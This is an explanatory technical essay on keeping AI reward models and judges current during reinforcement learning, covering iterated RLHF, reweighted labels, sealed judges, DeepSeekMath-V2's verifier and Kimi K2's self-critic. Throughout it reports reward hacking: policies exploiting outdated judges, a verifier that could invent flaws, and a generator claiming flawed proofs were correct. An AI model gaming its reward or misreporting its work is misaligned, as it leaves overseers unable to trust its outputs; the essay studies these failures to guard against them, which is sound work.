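Rentschler and Roberts put known answers into the judge's prompt. Trainers can also use fresh evidence of correctness to update the judge's weights, as DeepSeekMath-V2 and Kimi K2 do. In the basic version, trainers pause the policy's training, collect its latest answers, get labels for them, train the judge on those labels and resume training the policy. Each cycle is called a round.

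Retraining helps because a reward model usually learns from answers the policy wrote before reinforcement learning began, but has to grade answers written hundreds of steps later.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama show in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that even a judge trained on unlimited labels for early answers will usually grade later ones less well than a judge trained for them. A judge of limited size can't match people's preferences on every possible answer, so training finds the compromise with the smallest average error on the answers in the data. When the policy starts to write different answers, a different compromise would give the smallest error.

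### Judges and newer models' answers

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, measured how judges become outdated, but did not train a policy. They fine-tuned three judges, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, to pick the correct one of two answers to a hard mathematics problem. They trained one version of each judge on answers from weaker, mostly older models, which solved 17 to 26 percent of the problems, and another on answers from stronger, newer models, which solved 42 to 50 percent. Both answers in a pair came from the same model, so the judge couldn't rely on differences in style between models. A verdict counted as correct only if the judge picked the correct answer in both orders.

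Singh and colleagues trained three judges in three ways each, for nine settings in total. In all nine, the judge trained on weaker models' answers was less accurate on the stronger models' answers. Training on the stronger answers instead improved accuracy on them in every setting, by up to 7.6 percentage points for the largest judge. The gains were small when the judges only imitated correct judgments and larger when they also learned from incorrect ones.

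Both kinds of judge did best on the kind of answer they had learned from. Judges trained on weaker answers might have done worse on stronger ones because stronger models' mistakes are harder to spot, but that doesn't explain why judges trained on stronger answers were less accurate on weaker ones in eight of the nine settings.

A trainer can update an existing judge instead of training a new one from scratch. Singh and colleagues gave judges trained on older answers one extra pass through newer ones, which took about 1,000 training steps instead of 2,800. For two of the three judges, this brought nearly all the benefit of training from scratch on the newer answers. Two of the three also graded older answers better than a judge trained only on newer ones.

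Nearly all the judges were less accurate on questions that were not in their training data, and the largest judge's accuracy fell the most. A judge retrained on the policy's latest answers to familiar prompts may therefore still be less accurate when the prompts change.

These answers came from ordinary models that had never trained against the judges. The experiment therefore shows that a judge needs updating even when no model is exploiting it, but it can't show whether updating is enough when a policy is exploiting the judge.

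### Four rounds with a simulated true reward

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) did train a policy between updates to the judge in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), the judge is a reward model that learns people's preferences and then supplies the reward. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a large "gold" reward model as the standard of true quality. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy 410 million and the judge, in most runs, only 70 million.

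Each round had four steps:

1. The current policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions.
2. The gold model chose the better answer in each pair.
3. A new reward model learned from these choices, always starting from the same initial weights.
4. The policy trained against the new reward model for 6,000 steps of PPO.

Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds, with eight random seeds for nearly every setup. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model kept a positive score at similar divergences. The gap between the judge's reward and the gold score narrowed from round to round.

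For most methods, gains became small after the third round. With every method, the policy was still exploiting the judge slightly after the fourth. The researchers also compared the full distributions of the two models' scores, after rescaling both to the same mean and spread. These distributions moved apart again late in every round, which was only partly visible in the average scores.

The researchers then varied the data that each new judge learned from:

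| Data for the judge | Comparisons in round 4 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Newest round only | 1,000 | much better than a single round |
| Equal samples from all rounds | 1,000 | slightly better than newest only |
| Everything from all rounds | 4,000 | best |

The first two rows use the same amount of data, so the small difference between them suggests that examples from earlier rounds help a little. The larger difference between the second and third rows probably comes mostly from more data. But more data can't explain the whole benefit of retraining, because the judge in the first row learned from no more comparisons than the judge in round one.

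Keeping the old reward models helped less than keeping the old data. Averaging the scores or the weights of all the reward models so far was not significantly better than using the newest one. Combining helped more with 160-million-parameter reward models. By round four, taking the average or minimum of their scores came close to the pooled-data result.

### Restarting the policy

Wolf and colleagues got their best results by discarding the trained policy after each round and starting again from the original model. They carried over to the next round only the answers the old policy had written for labeling.

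Continuing training from the latest policy worked badly. The policy exploited the first judge, then the second, and its average gold score never rose above zero in rounds three and four. By then its answers were much less varied, and even a better judge can't reinforce good answers that the policy no longer produces.

As a compromise, Wolf and colleagues also tried starting the policy from weights between those it had at the beginning and end of the previous round. This steadily improved the average score but didn't fix the worst runs. It worked better with the larger judge, and they think it might eventually match full restarts.

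Restarting is safe but wasteful. With four equal rounds, the trainer throws away three quarters of the policy training. The final policy also trains for only one round, which limits how far it can progress. All four rounds took about 35 hours on a single GPU with these small models, but few developers would restart a run that takes weeks on thousands of GPUs.

The result also limits the usefulness of the estimate by Gao and colleagues that *k* rounds raise the final gold score by β *d* log *k*. The estimate assumes that the policy continues from one round to the next, which was the option that failed in this experiment. The formula predicts diminishing returns, with the second round adding 0.69 β *d*, the third 0.41 β *d* and the fourth 0.29 β *d*.

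A trainer who wants to continue should therefore retrain the judge before true quality falls, or go back to a checkpoint from before the fall. Both require outside evidence of when the fall begins. Wolf and colleagues likewise recommend early stopping when the trainer doesn't restart the policy.

### Does repeated retraining settle down?

A judge is stable if optimizing a policy against it and then retraining it on the policy's answers produces the same judge. Wolf and colleagues connect this idea to a theorem about models whose predictions change the data they are later trained on. Repeated retraining is guaranteed to converge on a stable model only if several conditions hold, including that a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data.

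Reinforcement learning often violates that condition. Suppose a judge scores one kind of answer 0.50 and another 0.51 (invented figures). A policy that trains for long enough will write almost nothing but the second kind. If retraining the judge lowers the second score to 0.49, the policy will switch almost entirely to the first kind. This small change in the judge replaces nearly all the data for the next round.

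The theorem's guarantee therefore doesn't apply, but retraining may still work. In the experiment, exploitation mostly decreased over the four rounds. Four rounds are too few to rule out a longer cycle in which the policy returns to a trick the judge no longer detects, which is another reason to keep old examples in the judge's training data.

### Reweighting old labels

New labels are expensive, so Ackermann and colleagues tried to update the judge using only the old ones. They used *importance weighting*, a technique for estimating an average over one population from a sample of another. When they retrain the judge, an old comparison counts for more if the current policy is more likely than the original one to write the answers in it.

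For a comparison between answers A and B, the weight is

weight = (current probability of A ÷ original probability of A) × (current probability of B ÷ original probability of B)

Here are two old comparisons, with invented probabilities:

| Old comparison | First answer, original → current | Second answer, original → current | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two detailed answers | 0.02 → 0.04 | 0.01 → 0.03 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
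| Two brief answers | 0.04 → 0.02 | 0.06 → 0.03 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |

The policy is now more likely to write detailed answers, so the first comparison counts 24 times as much as the second. The labels stay the same. With enough data, the weighted average of the judge's errors on old answers equals its average error on the answers the policy writes now.

In practice, the weights become unreliable as the policy moves away from its starting point. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so small changes multiply. If each token of a 100-token answer becomes 5 percent more likely, the whole answer becomes about 130 times as likely. A comparison between two such answers gets a weight of about 17,000. If 999 other comparisons each have a weight of 1, this one accounts for 95 percent of the total, and the judge would learn almost everything from a single label.

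Ackermann and colleagues prove an upper limit on the judge's error that reflects this problem. The limit grows in proportion to the largest weight, and the part that depends directly on sample size shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. If the largest weight doubles, keeping that part the same size therefore takes four times as many comparisons.

Reweighting also can't add examples that the old data lack. In the summarization experiments, the original policy wrote about 557,000 answers for the judge's training data. A trick that this policy used once in ten million answers would probably be missing, in which case reweighting couldn't train the judge to reject it.

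To limit the weights, Ackermann and colleagues raised each one to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of 17,000 into 1.01. The judge no longer depends on a few labels, but the correction is far weaker than the theory requires.

### How much the reweighting helped

Ackermann and colleagues trained the policy on 100,000 answers, retrained the judge with the new weights, and repeated this for up to three stages in their main experiments. At each stage, they also reset the drift penalty to measure distance from the current policy instead of the original one. The table shows how often a reward model with eight billion parameters, used in place of human raters, preferred the policy's answer to a reference answer. The middle column shows a rival method that creates its own labels.

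| Policy and task | One judge throughout | Judge retrained on pseudo-labels | Judge retrained with weights, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 57.1% | 73.6% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 72.8% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 21.3% | 23.6% | 24.5% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, chat | 66.1% | 60.8% | 69.5% |

Reweighting did best in all four settings, though the gains in chat were small. A separate test with the 1B policy on summaries suggests that much of the benefit came from resetting the drift penalty. With one judge throughout, the policy won 59.6 percent of comparisons. Resetting the penalty while keeping the original judge raised this to 67.5 percent, and the full method reached 71.7 percent. Resetting the penalty alone accounted for about two thirds of the gain, but these figures come from single runs, so the exact share is uncertain.

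The win rate kept rising with more stages, from 68.6 percent after two to 71.7 after three, 74.4 after four and 74.9 after five. As in the experiment by Wolf and colleagues, later updates helped much less than earlier ones.

### New ground truth or the judge's own verdicts

A trainer can retrain the judge either on new ground truth from people, a program or an experiment, or on labels that a model gives to the policy's latest answers. Both methods expose the judge to those answers, but only new ground truth can correct a mistaken verdict.

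Suppose a judge gives a polished wrong answer a 70 percent chance of being correct. If the trainer turns that verdict into a "correct" label and retrains the judge on it, the judge's estimate moves toward 100 percent. A label from a reliable human grader would move the estimate toward zero. Reweighting uses genuine labels, but only for old answers, so it falls between the two methods.

The pseudo-labels in the table above came from the policy's own answers. For each prompt, the policy wrote ten answers, and another model grouped those with the same meaning. If the largest group was big enough, its answers counted as better than those in any other group. Retraining the judge on these labels lowered the win rate in three of four settings compared with leaving the judge alone. Ackermann and colleagues wrote their own version of the method because they found no public code, so its original developers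 might have got better results. Still, the method has the same weakness as training on majority votes.

Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Keep or Roll Back?*, directly compared a judge's labels with ground truth in simulated robots and self-driving cars. The judge chose which behavior the policy should imitate, and the policy then trained on those examples. After each round, or generation, a judge decided whether to keep the new policy or go back to the old one.

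For driving, the judge was a critic that predicted a rule-based score between 0 and 1. It retrained on the true scores of new driving plans in some runs and on its own preferences between plans in others. The researchers compared the improvement in the critic's scores with the actual improvement in Boston, a city the policy never trained on. In the first generation, the critic overstated the improvement by 0.095 when it retrained on its own preferences and by 0.045 when it retrained on true scores.

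With the critic that retrained on its own preferences, the loop kept one new policy in each of three runs, and each was worse in Boston than the policy it replaced. The loop kept no such policies when the critic had true scores.

True scores didn't close the gap completely, partly because some gains on the loop's driving scenes were real but didn't carry over to new scenes. In a set of control runs, a judge that made no errors on the loop's scenes would still have accepted 8 of 15 new policies, even though all 15 got worse in Boston. Fresh labels for a policy's training prompts can't reveal this kind of failure, so a trainer also needs some prompts that neither the policy nor the judge has trained on.

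### A refresh without failures

The robots had to place objects in a basket, and the judge was a classifier that labeled each attempt a success or a failure. It retrained on its own labels after each generation. In three generations of one run, its new training data contained no failures, and it then missed the next policy's failures.

Any classifier trained only on examples labeled "success" can minimize its training error by answering "success" every time. It doesn't need to learn what a failure looks like, and it can lose what it knew before. The risk grows as the policy improves, because failures become rare, and a lenient judge adds to it by labeling some of the remaining failures as successes. Keeping confirmed failures from earlier rounds in the training data would be a simple protection.

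The classifier also made errors that were not caused by a faulty refresh. In one generation, the policy often held the object at the edge of the basket, which looked like a successful placement. The classifier accepted 65 of 196 failures as successes. Huang and colleagues tried five ready-made judges on the same recordings, and three of them accepted more failures than the classifier did. The largest judge accepted the fewest failures but rejected about 31 percent of true successes.

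Retraining the classifier usually made little difference. When the researchers repeated the decisions with a classifier frozen before the loop began, only 7 of 114 changed, and no run kept a different policy. This comparison is useful for any trainer who plans to retrain a judge on its own labels, because if the frozen judge makes the same decisions, retraining adds work and a new way to fail without adding much information.

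### Keeping the judge current isn't enough

In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) tested whether a judge that changes with the policy does better than a frozen copy. They trained a 1.7B model on simulated customer-service tasks with procedural rules, such as checking a precondition before acting. The untrained model almost always failed these tasks, so a reward for success gave it little to learn from. They added a penalty for breaking a rule, assigned either by a program or by a critic that was the same model as the policy.

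| Source of the penalty | Violations per episode | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| Program | 0.38 ± 0.44 | 0.33 ± 0.47 |
| Live critic | 0.94 ± 0.05 | 0 |
| Frozen critic | 0.93 ± 0.02 | 0 |

The live and frozen critics failed alike, so the cause was neither an outdated judge nor a changing one. Li and Shi blame what they call a false-positive rate of about 6 percent. The critics caught every real violation, but about 6 percent of the actions they flagged broke no rule. This figure is a share of flagged actions, so it isn't comparable with the share of wrong answers that a judge accepts. These errors also punish acceptable behavior rather than reward bad behavior.

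Their explanation is plausible because penalizing allowed actions can discourage the steps needed to finish a task, but the experiment doesn't isolate that cause. A direct test would make the program raise the same share of false alarms. The program's results also varied widely over three runs. Its average success and spread match one run that succeeded completely and two that failed.

In a separate test on airline customer service, a similar critic predicted fairly well which recorded attempts had failed. But when the researchers used its verdicts as a training reward, the policy's performance fell to zero. Training on task outcomes alone raised performance from 0.09 to 0.50. A judge useful for sorting finished answers may therefore be a poor source of reward, and updating it along with the policy doesn't fix that.

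*J-Zero* (August 2026) reports that a judge trained together with the policy improved slightly on a fixed benchmark. Joint training therefore doesn't have to damage a judge's general ability, but a small gain on a fixed benchmark is weak evidence that the policy's newest answers won't fool the judge.

### Labels and a moving target

Every round of retraining on ground truth requires new labels. In the experiment by Wolf and colleagues, a model supplied 1,000 labels per round almost for free. For the retailer's sales report, an expert would have to check each explanation, and this gets harder as the policy's mistakes become less obvious. If the policy becomes better at the task than the people who label its answers, the new labels will contain errors that the policy can learn to exploit too.

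Pooling the data also takes more computing. If each round adds 1,000 comparisons, four judges trained on pooled data process 10,000 comparisons in total per pass, compared with 4,000 for judges trained only on the newest data. Retraining the judge still takes much less computing than training the policy. In one of Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, training with one judge took 549 minutes, and retraining the judge twice brought the total to 653 minutes, 19 percent more.

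Ackermann and colleagues got better final results when they let the policy train on 100,000 answers before each update than when they updated the judge more often. They suspect the cause was resetting PPO's reward-predicting network whenever the judge changed. The network's predictions were poor for roughly the first 20,000 answers after each reset, so with frequent updates the policy was learning from bad estimates much of the time.

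GRPO has no value network, so it may tolerate more frequent judge updates. But the policy still has to unlearn habits that the previous judge rewarded, and the experiment with continued policies shows that it may fail to.

### Scores from different judges

Retraining also breaks the reward curve. Reward models usually learn from comparisons, using the formula

probability that A is better than B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(B's score − A's score))

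Only the difference between the scores matters. Scores of 1 and 0 give A a 73 percent chance of being better, and so do scores of 101 and 100. The training data doesn't fix the zero point, so a new judge may give every answer a higher or lower score than the old one did.

Retraining can make a judge stricter or more lenient, even if it always marks answers from 0 to 10. This does little harm to GRPO's updates, which compare answers within a group, as long as the same version of the judge scores the whole group. But it makes the reward curve misleading. If the average reward rises from 5 to 6 after a judge update, the policy may have improved, or the judge may have become more lenient.

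The simplest remedy is to have one version of the judge score the old and new policies on the same prompts. This makes the scores comparable, but they still contain that judge's errors. Huang and colleagues therefore gave the final decision to a "sealed" judge that the training loop could not access or influence. In their simulations, the sealed judge was the true task score on conditions outside the loop's own data.

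The sealed judge scores the old and new policies on one test condition at a time and records the difference. After each comparison, a statistical test calculates a range for the average improvement, using a method that stays valid however often someone checks the result. If the whole range is above zero, the loop keeps the new policy. If the whole range is below zero, or the test reaches its limit without a decision, the loop goes back to the old policy.

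On 76 pairs of driving policies with known differences, the sealed test accepted 11 of 12 real improvements and none of 59 losses. It also prevented the opposite mistake, in which a retrained judge becomes too strict. In another driving loop, 11 new policies improved on the starting policy in the unseen city. The sealed test accepted all 11, while the loop's own critic accepted only one. The loop's final policy scored 0.674 when the loop used the sealed test and 0.649 when it used the critic, up from 0.638 at the start.

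For driving and robotics, a simulator can supply the sealed scores. For essays or research reports, the trainer would need expert grades or a separate reference judge, and the Meta and Yale policies fooled such a judge without training on its scores. The statistical test controls errors caused by chance, but it can't correct for a sealed judge that scores wrong answers higher.

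## Two deployed systems that retrain their judge: DeepSeekMath-V2 and Kimi K2

Retraining a judge requires new labels, which DeepSeek and Moonshot AI got in different ways. DeepSeek had the judge itself label new answers, using far more computation than an ordinary verdict takes. Moonshot took labels from tasks that a program can check and used them to update a judge that also grades tasks a program can't check.

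DeepSeek used its method on mathematical proofs. Many proof problems have no final answer to check against an answer key, and a correct answer can follow from a faulty argument. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write proofs in ordinary language and to judge them without a reference solution. They call the policy the *generator* and the judge the *verifier*.

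### A verifier trained on expert scores

The team collected 17,503 problems from the website Art of Problem Solving, mostly from olympiads and similar contests. An existing DeepSeek model wrote proofs and revised them several times, because its first attempts tended to be short and full of errors. Mathematicians then scored a sample of the proofs. They gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to a proof with a fatal error or gap.

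The verifier reads a problem and a proof, describes any flaws and gives a score on the same scale. The team trained it with GRPO, using the reward

verifier's reward = format × (1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|)

where the format term is 1 if the response contains both an analysis and a score, and 0 otherwise.

The verifier can earn this reward in full even if it invents the error it reports. Suppose a proof fails because step 4 assumes the result it is meant to prove. The verifier could give the proof 0 but blame an arithmetic error in step 2 that doesn't exist.

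To close the loophole, experts also scored a set of the verifier's analyses, according to whether the reported flaws existed and justified the score. The team trained another model, the *meta-verifier*, to predict these expert scores, and added its output to the formula:

verifier's reward = format × (1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|) × meta-verifier's score

Because the terms are multiplied, a verifier that gives the correct score but invents a flaw earns nothing if the meta-verifier gives its analysis 0. The team also trained the improved verifier on the meta-verifier's data, so one model could do both verification and meta-verification.

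On held-out proofs, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its scores stayed the same. But the meta-verifier measured that quality, and the verifier had been trained to get high scores from the meta-verifier, so the rise is closer to a reward curve than to an independent test. Shao, Luo and colleagues don't report expert scores for the same comparison.

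### Rewarding the generator for admitting flaws

In the simplest version of the method, the generator's reward is the verifier's score. The team noticed that when they asked the generator to write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to declare the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore had it add a self-analysis in the verifier's format, and changed the reward:

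generator's reward = format × (0.76 × verifier's score + 0.24 × self-analysis score)

self-analysis score = (1 − |generator's own score − verifier's score|) × meta-verification score

The table shows the highest reward the generator can earn in each case, assuming a meta-verification score of 1.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
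| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |

A generator that can't find a proof earns more by reporting the failure than by claiming success, but a correct proof still earns far more. The last row shows that if the verifier wrongly accepts a proof with a fatal flaw, a generator that reports the flaw earns less than one that hides it. This happens because the formula rewards agreement with the verifier, so it rewards honesty only when the verifier is right.

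### Labeling harder proofs automatically

As the generator improved, it wrote flawed proofs that the verifier could miss in a single reading. These proofs are valuable training data for the verifier, but someone has to label them. At first, experts did this with the help of several verifier analyses per proof. The team then automated the work, reasoning that more readings are more likely to catch a real flaw and that confirming a reported flaw is easier than finding one. The procedure has five parts:

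1. The verifier analyzes the proof *n* times, independently.
2. For each analysis that reports a flaw, with a score of 0 or 0.5, the model writes *m* meta-verifications. The analysis counts as valid if a majority of them confirm it.
3. If at least *k* of the analyses that gave the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score as its label.
4. If no analysis reports a valid flaw, the label is 1.
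5. In all other cases, the team discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

Shao, Luo and colleagues don't give the values of *n*, *m* and *k*. Here is the circular proof from above with invented results for *n* = 8, *m* = 5 and *k* = 2:

| Analysis | Score | Reported flaw | Confirmations | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 1 | none | not needed | |
| 6 | 0.5 | missing detail in step 2 | 1 of 5 | no |
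| 7 | 0 | step 4 is circular | 5 of 5 | yes |
| 8 | 0 | step 4 is circular | 4 of 5 | yes |

The lowest score is 0, and both analyses that gave it are valid, so the label is 0. A majority vote among the eight analyses would have called the proof correct. If the meta-verifications had confirmed only analysis 7, the proof would have had too few valid analyses for a label of 0, but the valid flaw would have ruled out a label of 1, so the team would have discarded the proof or asked an expert. If the meta-verifications had confirmed none of the three reported flaws, the flawed proof would have received a label of 1.

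This procedure replaced human labeling entirely in the last two training iterations. The team says the procedure's labels agreed well with expert judgments in quality checks, but gives no figures.

### More computation for the judge than for the policy

The verifier is no larger or more knowledgeable than the generator, because in each iteration the team trained the verifier first and then started the generator from the verifier's weights. From the second iteration on, the new verifier started from a checkpoint that combined the skills of verifying and writing proofs. The verifier's advantage comes from reading each proof many times, while the generator has to get the proof right in one attempt.

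If one reading catches a particular flaw with probability *p*, and the readings are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* readings catches it is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each reading has a 20 percent chance of catching the flaw, 14 readings will catch it 95 percent of the time. At 5 percent, it takes 59 readings, and at 1 percent, 299. The judge can therefore still catch flaws as they become subtler, but the number of readings it needs grows quickly. Requiring two or more valid analyses raises that number further.

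Extra readings also produce false alarms. If each reading has a 10 percent chance of reporting a flaw that isn't there, 64 readings will produce at least one false alarm for 99.9 percent of correct proofs. The meta-verifications are needed to filter these out.

Labels made this way can teach the verifier something new, unlike the pseudo-labels in the retraining experiments, which mostly repeated a model's existing judgments. In the example, five of eight readings approved the circular proof. Training on the label 0 should make approval less likely, so that a single reading agrees more often with the result of many.

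This fails when the verifier never detects a certain kind of error, because *p* is then zero and more readings don't help. The procedure labels the flawed proof correct, and retraining on that label reinforces the verifier's mistake.

### What experts scored and what the verifier scored

Shao, Luo and colleagues tested the final model on six sets of problems. Experts graded four of them, and the team's own verifier graded the other two.

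| Test | Scored by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | experts | 5 of 6 problems solved |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | experts | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on another |
| Putnam 2024, for undergraduates | experts | 118 of 120 points; best human score 90 |
| IMO-ProofBench, 60 problems | experts | ahead of Google DeepMind's Deep Think on the basic half, competitive on the advanced half |
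| 91 in-house contest problems | own verifier | ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subject areas |
| IMO 2024 shortlist, 31 problems | own verifier | scores rise as the model revises its proofs |

The expert grades are strong evidence that the finished system works. For the three contests at the top of the table, the model wrote 64 proofs of each problem, analyzed each proof 64 times and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 analyses. The proofs of all 20 problems it fully solved passed every analysis. On the problems it didn't fully solve, the model usually identified the real flaws in its proofs. So even after extensive training against the verifier, passing every analysis was still a useful sign that a proof was correct, at least on these 24 problems.

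Results from DeepSeek's own verifier are much weaker evidence. DeepSeek's generator was trained to score well with verifiers from the same line, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were not, so the comparison favors DeepSeek's model even if the verifier is fairly accurate.

None of these tests shows whether the verifier stayed ahead of the generator throughout training. To check this, the team would need experts to score the generator's newest proofs in every iteration, and would use those scores to track the verifier's false-positive rate. The team doesn't report that rate over time. It also didn't train a second generator against a frozen verifier, so the results can't show how much of the success came from retraining the verifier.

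### Flawed proofs that today's models accept

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) give more recent evidence in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* that proof checking is still hard. They collected 888 model-written proofs for undergraduate and doctoral-level problems, and experts marked each proof as valid or invalid and located the errors. The researchers then asked eleven models to judge the proofs and explain their verdicts. They counted rejections both by the verdict alone and by whether the reasons also agreed with the experts' analysis.

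| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Rejected for sound reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% | 32.0% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a later general model from DeepSeek, had the highest share of sound rejections, but it still failed to soundly reject 44 percent of the invalid proofs. The gap between the last two columns shows that models often reject an invalid proof for a flaw that doesn't exist or doesn't matter, which supports DeepSeek's decision to check the reasons as well as the score.

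These figures are for single verdicts, without DeepSeek's repeated readings. The benchmark also favors difficult cases, because Kong and colleagues kept proofs on which another model gave conflicting verdicts when it judged them repeatedly, and dropped those that were trivial to judge.

They also trained their own verifier from a 35-billion-parameter model, adding features one at a time. On 94 held-out proofs, rewarding the verifier only for correct verdicts raised the share of invalid proofs it rejected from 51.6 to 67.3 percent. Rewarding it for sound reasons as well raised the share to 72.1 percent. Unlike DeepSeek's meta-verifier, the model that scored these reasons could compare them with an expert's analysis.

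After further training on more varied proofs, the verifier rejected 77.0 percent of invalid proofs. When a proof had to pass eight separate readings to be accepted, the share of invalid proofs rejected rose to 85.0 percent, while the share of valid proofs accepted fell only from 81.4 to 79.4 percent.

Fifteen percent of the invalid proofs passed all eight readings. Almost none would have if every invalid proof had an independent 23 percent chance of passing each reading. The verifier's misses are concentrated on particular proofs that it repeatedly approves, and more readings of the same kind would help little with those.

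A judge that shares its weights with an improving policy may get better at catching errors too. On 31 problems that appeared in both parts of the benchmark, models that wrote better proofs were also better at rejecting invalid ones for sound reasons, with a correlation of 0.78. But these models also tended to reject more valid proofs. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, nearly always because it treated a harmless omission or choice of notation as a serious error. The comparison covers only eleven models, so neither trend is certain.

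### Nemotron's unanimous panel

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, September 2026) describes how NVIDIA researchers trained Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open-weight model with 550 billion parameters, to write olympiad proofs. Their reinforcement learning reward largely follows DeepSeekMath-V2 but omits the self-analysis. They don't alternate between training the judge and the policy, so their work is more a test of repeated judging than of retraining.

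During the reinforcement learning run, the reward and the scores from an outside judge, GPT-5.5, both rose quickly. The finished system, which entered IMO 2026, provides more informative evidence. Two trained versions of the model, one from supervised fine-tuning and one from reinforcement learning, each judged every proof eight times. The system accepted a proof only if it received full marks in all 16 judgments.

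The system scored 30 of 42 points, one above the gold-medal threshold. The panel had accepted proofs of four problems, and the official graders gave all four full marks. On the other two problems, the system submitted its best available proofs and received one point each. Its own verifier estimated the total at about 32 points, as did a jury of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that graded the proofs after the contest. Both gave the two weak proofs too much credit, which Moshkov and colleagues attribute to a blind spot the models share. The error was only about two points, but comparing the verifier with the jury would not have revealed it.

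Moshkov and colleagues also tested different rules on 300 proofs, using the jury's verdicts as ground truth:

| Judges | Approvals required | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| Reinforcement learning version | 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| Fine-tuned version | 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Both trained versions | 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
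| Both trained versions | 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| Both trained versions | 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |

The two trained versions caught some of each other's errors. On its own, the fine-tuned version accepted eight wrong proofs, six of which the other version rejected. Training two versions of the same original model is an inexpensive way to vary the judges.

The unanimous rule rejects four out of five correct proofs. That is tolerable in a search, where a wrongly rejected proof only delays the result. If the rule were used to label training data, it would mark most correct proofs as flawed and teach the verifier to reject correct proofs. To prevent this, DeepSeek requires other readings to confirm each flaw.

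One of the 25 accepted proofs contained an invalid symmetry argument, and the jury gave it 0 out of 7. Each of the three versions of the model had judged the proof eight times and given it full marks every time. DeepSeek's procedure, applied to those 24 verdicts, would have labeled the proof correct and added it to the verifier's training data.

### Kimi K2 as its own critic

DeepSeek's later labels are for the right kind of task but may be wrong. Moonshot's are usually right because they come from programs, but they don't cover the tasks on which the judge most needs help.

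The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model with about a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. Much of its reinforcement learning used programmatic checks. Moonshot used code to check instructions such as length limits, and a language model to check vaguer ones. It added a separate check for false claims of having followed an instruction.

Creative writing and open-ended questions have no such checks. Kimi's own announcement of the model also gives the research report as a typical example. For these tasks, the model judges its own answers:

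1. In its role as *actor*, K2 writes several answers to a request.
2. In its role as *critic*, K2 compares the answers in pairs, using a set of rubrics, and ranks them.
3. Training makes the higher-ranked answers more likely.

Before reinforcement learning, Moonshot taught the model to act as a critic by fine-tuning it on examples of people's preferences.

The rubrics come in three kinds. Core rubrics cover clarity and relevance, natural conversation, and an objective tone without flattery. Prescriptive rubrics are meant to prevent reward hacking. One forbids opening with praise for the user or the question, and another targets sentences that explain why the answer is good. The third kind, written by staff, covers particular types of request. Moonshot made some rubrics mandatory, but the critic can weigh the others against its own preferences.

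The rule against self-justification addresses a weakness seen in several of the experiments above, where policies learned to endorse their own answers. But a fixed rule blocks only the trick it describes, and it can have side effects. Moonshot warns that its rubrics may favor confident answers even when the question is uncertain, because they penalize disclaimers and phrases such as "I might be wrong".

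### Updating the critic with checkable tasks

During reinforcement learning, Moonshot continually updates the critic using the policy's latest answers to checkable tasks. The report doesn't give the training objective. As an illustration, suppose K2 writes two programs for the same task and only one passes the unit tests. If the critic ranks the failing program higher because its comments are tidier, Moonshot can use the test result to correct the critic. Because the programs come from the current policy, the updates cover the policy's latest mistakes as well as those it made before reinforcement learning began.

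K2 is trained directly as a judge, using evidence from outside the model. In the self-grading experiment of Rentschler and Roberts, by contrast, the updates trained the policy's solutions and changed its judgments only as a side effect.

Moonshot expects these lessons to carry over to tasks without checks, and writes that the critic "continuously recalibrates its evaluation standards in lockstep with the policy's evolution". Some transfer is plausible, since a critic trained to mark down confident prose around a wrong calculation may also examine the figures in the retailer's sales report more carefully. But unit tests contain no information about whether the report should have accounted for seasonal changes, or whether one essay is more original than another.

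### What Moonshot measured

The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* gives three results for open-ended tasks, all for the finished model. On Arena-Hard v2, the benchmark that the Llama policies at Meta and Yale learned to exploit, K2 scored 85.0 in creative writing and 54.5 on hard prompts. On Moonshot's private set of Chinese user requests, K2's answers beat ChatGPT-4o's in 65.4 percent of comparisons, lost in 17.0 percent, and tied in the rest. On the public LMSYS Arena, where users compare anonymous answers, K2 ranked fifth overall in July 2025, based on more than 3,000 votes.

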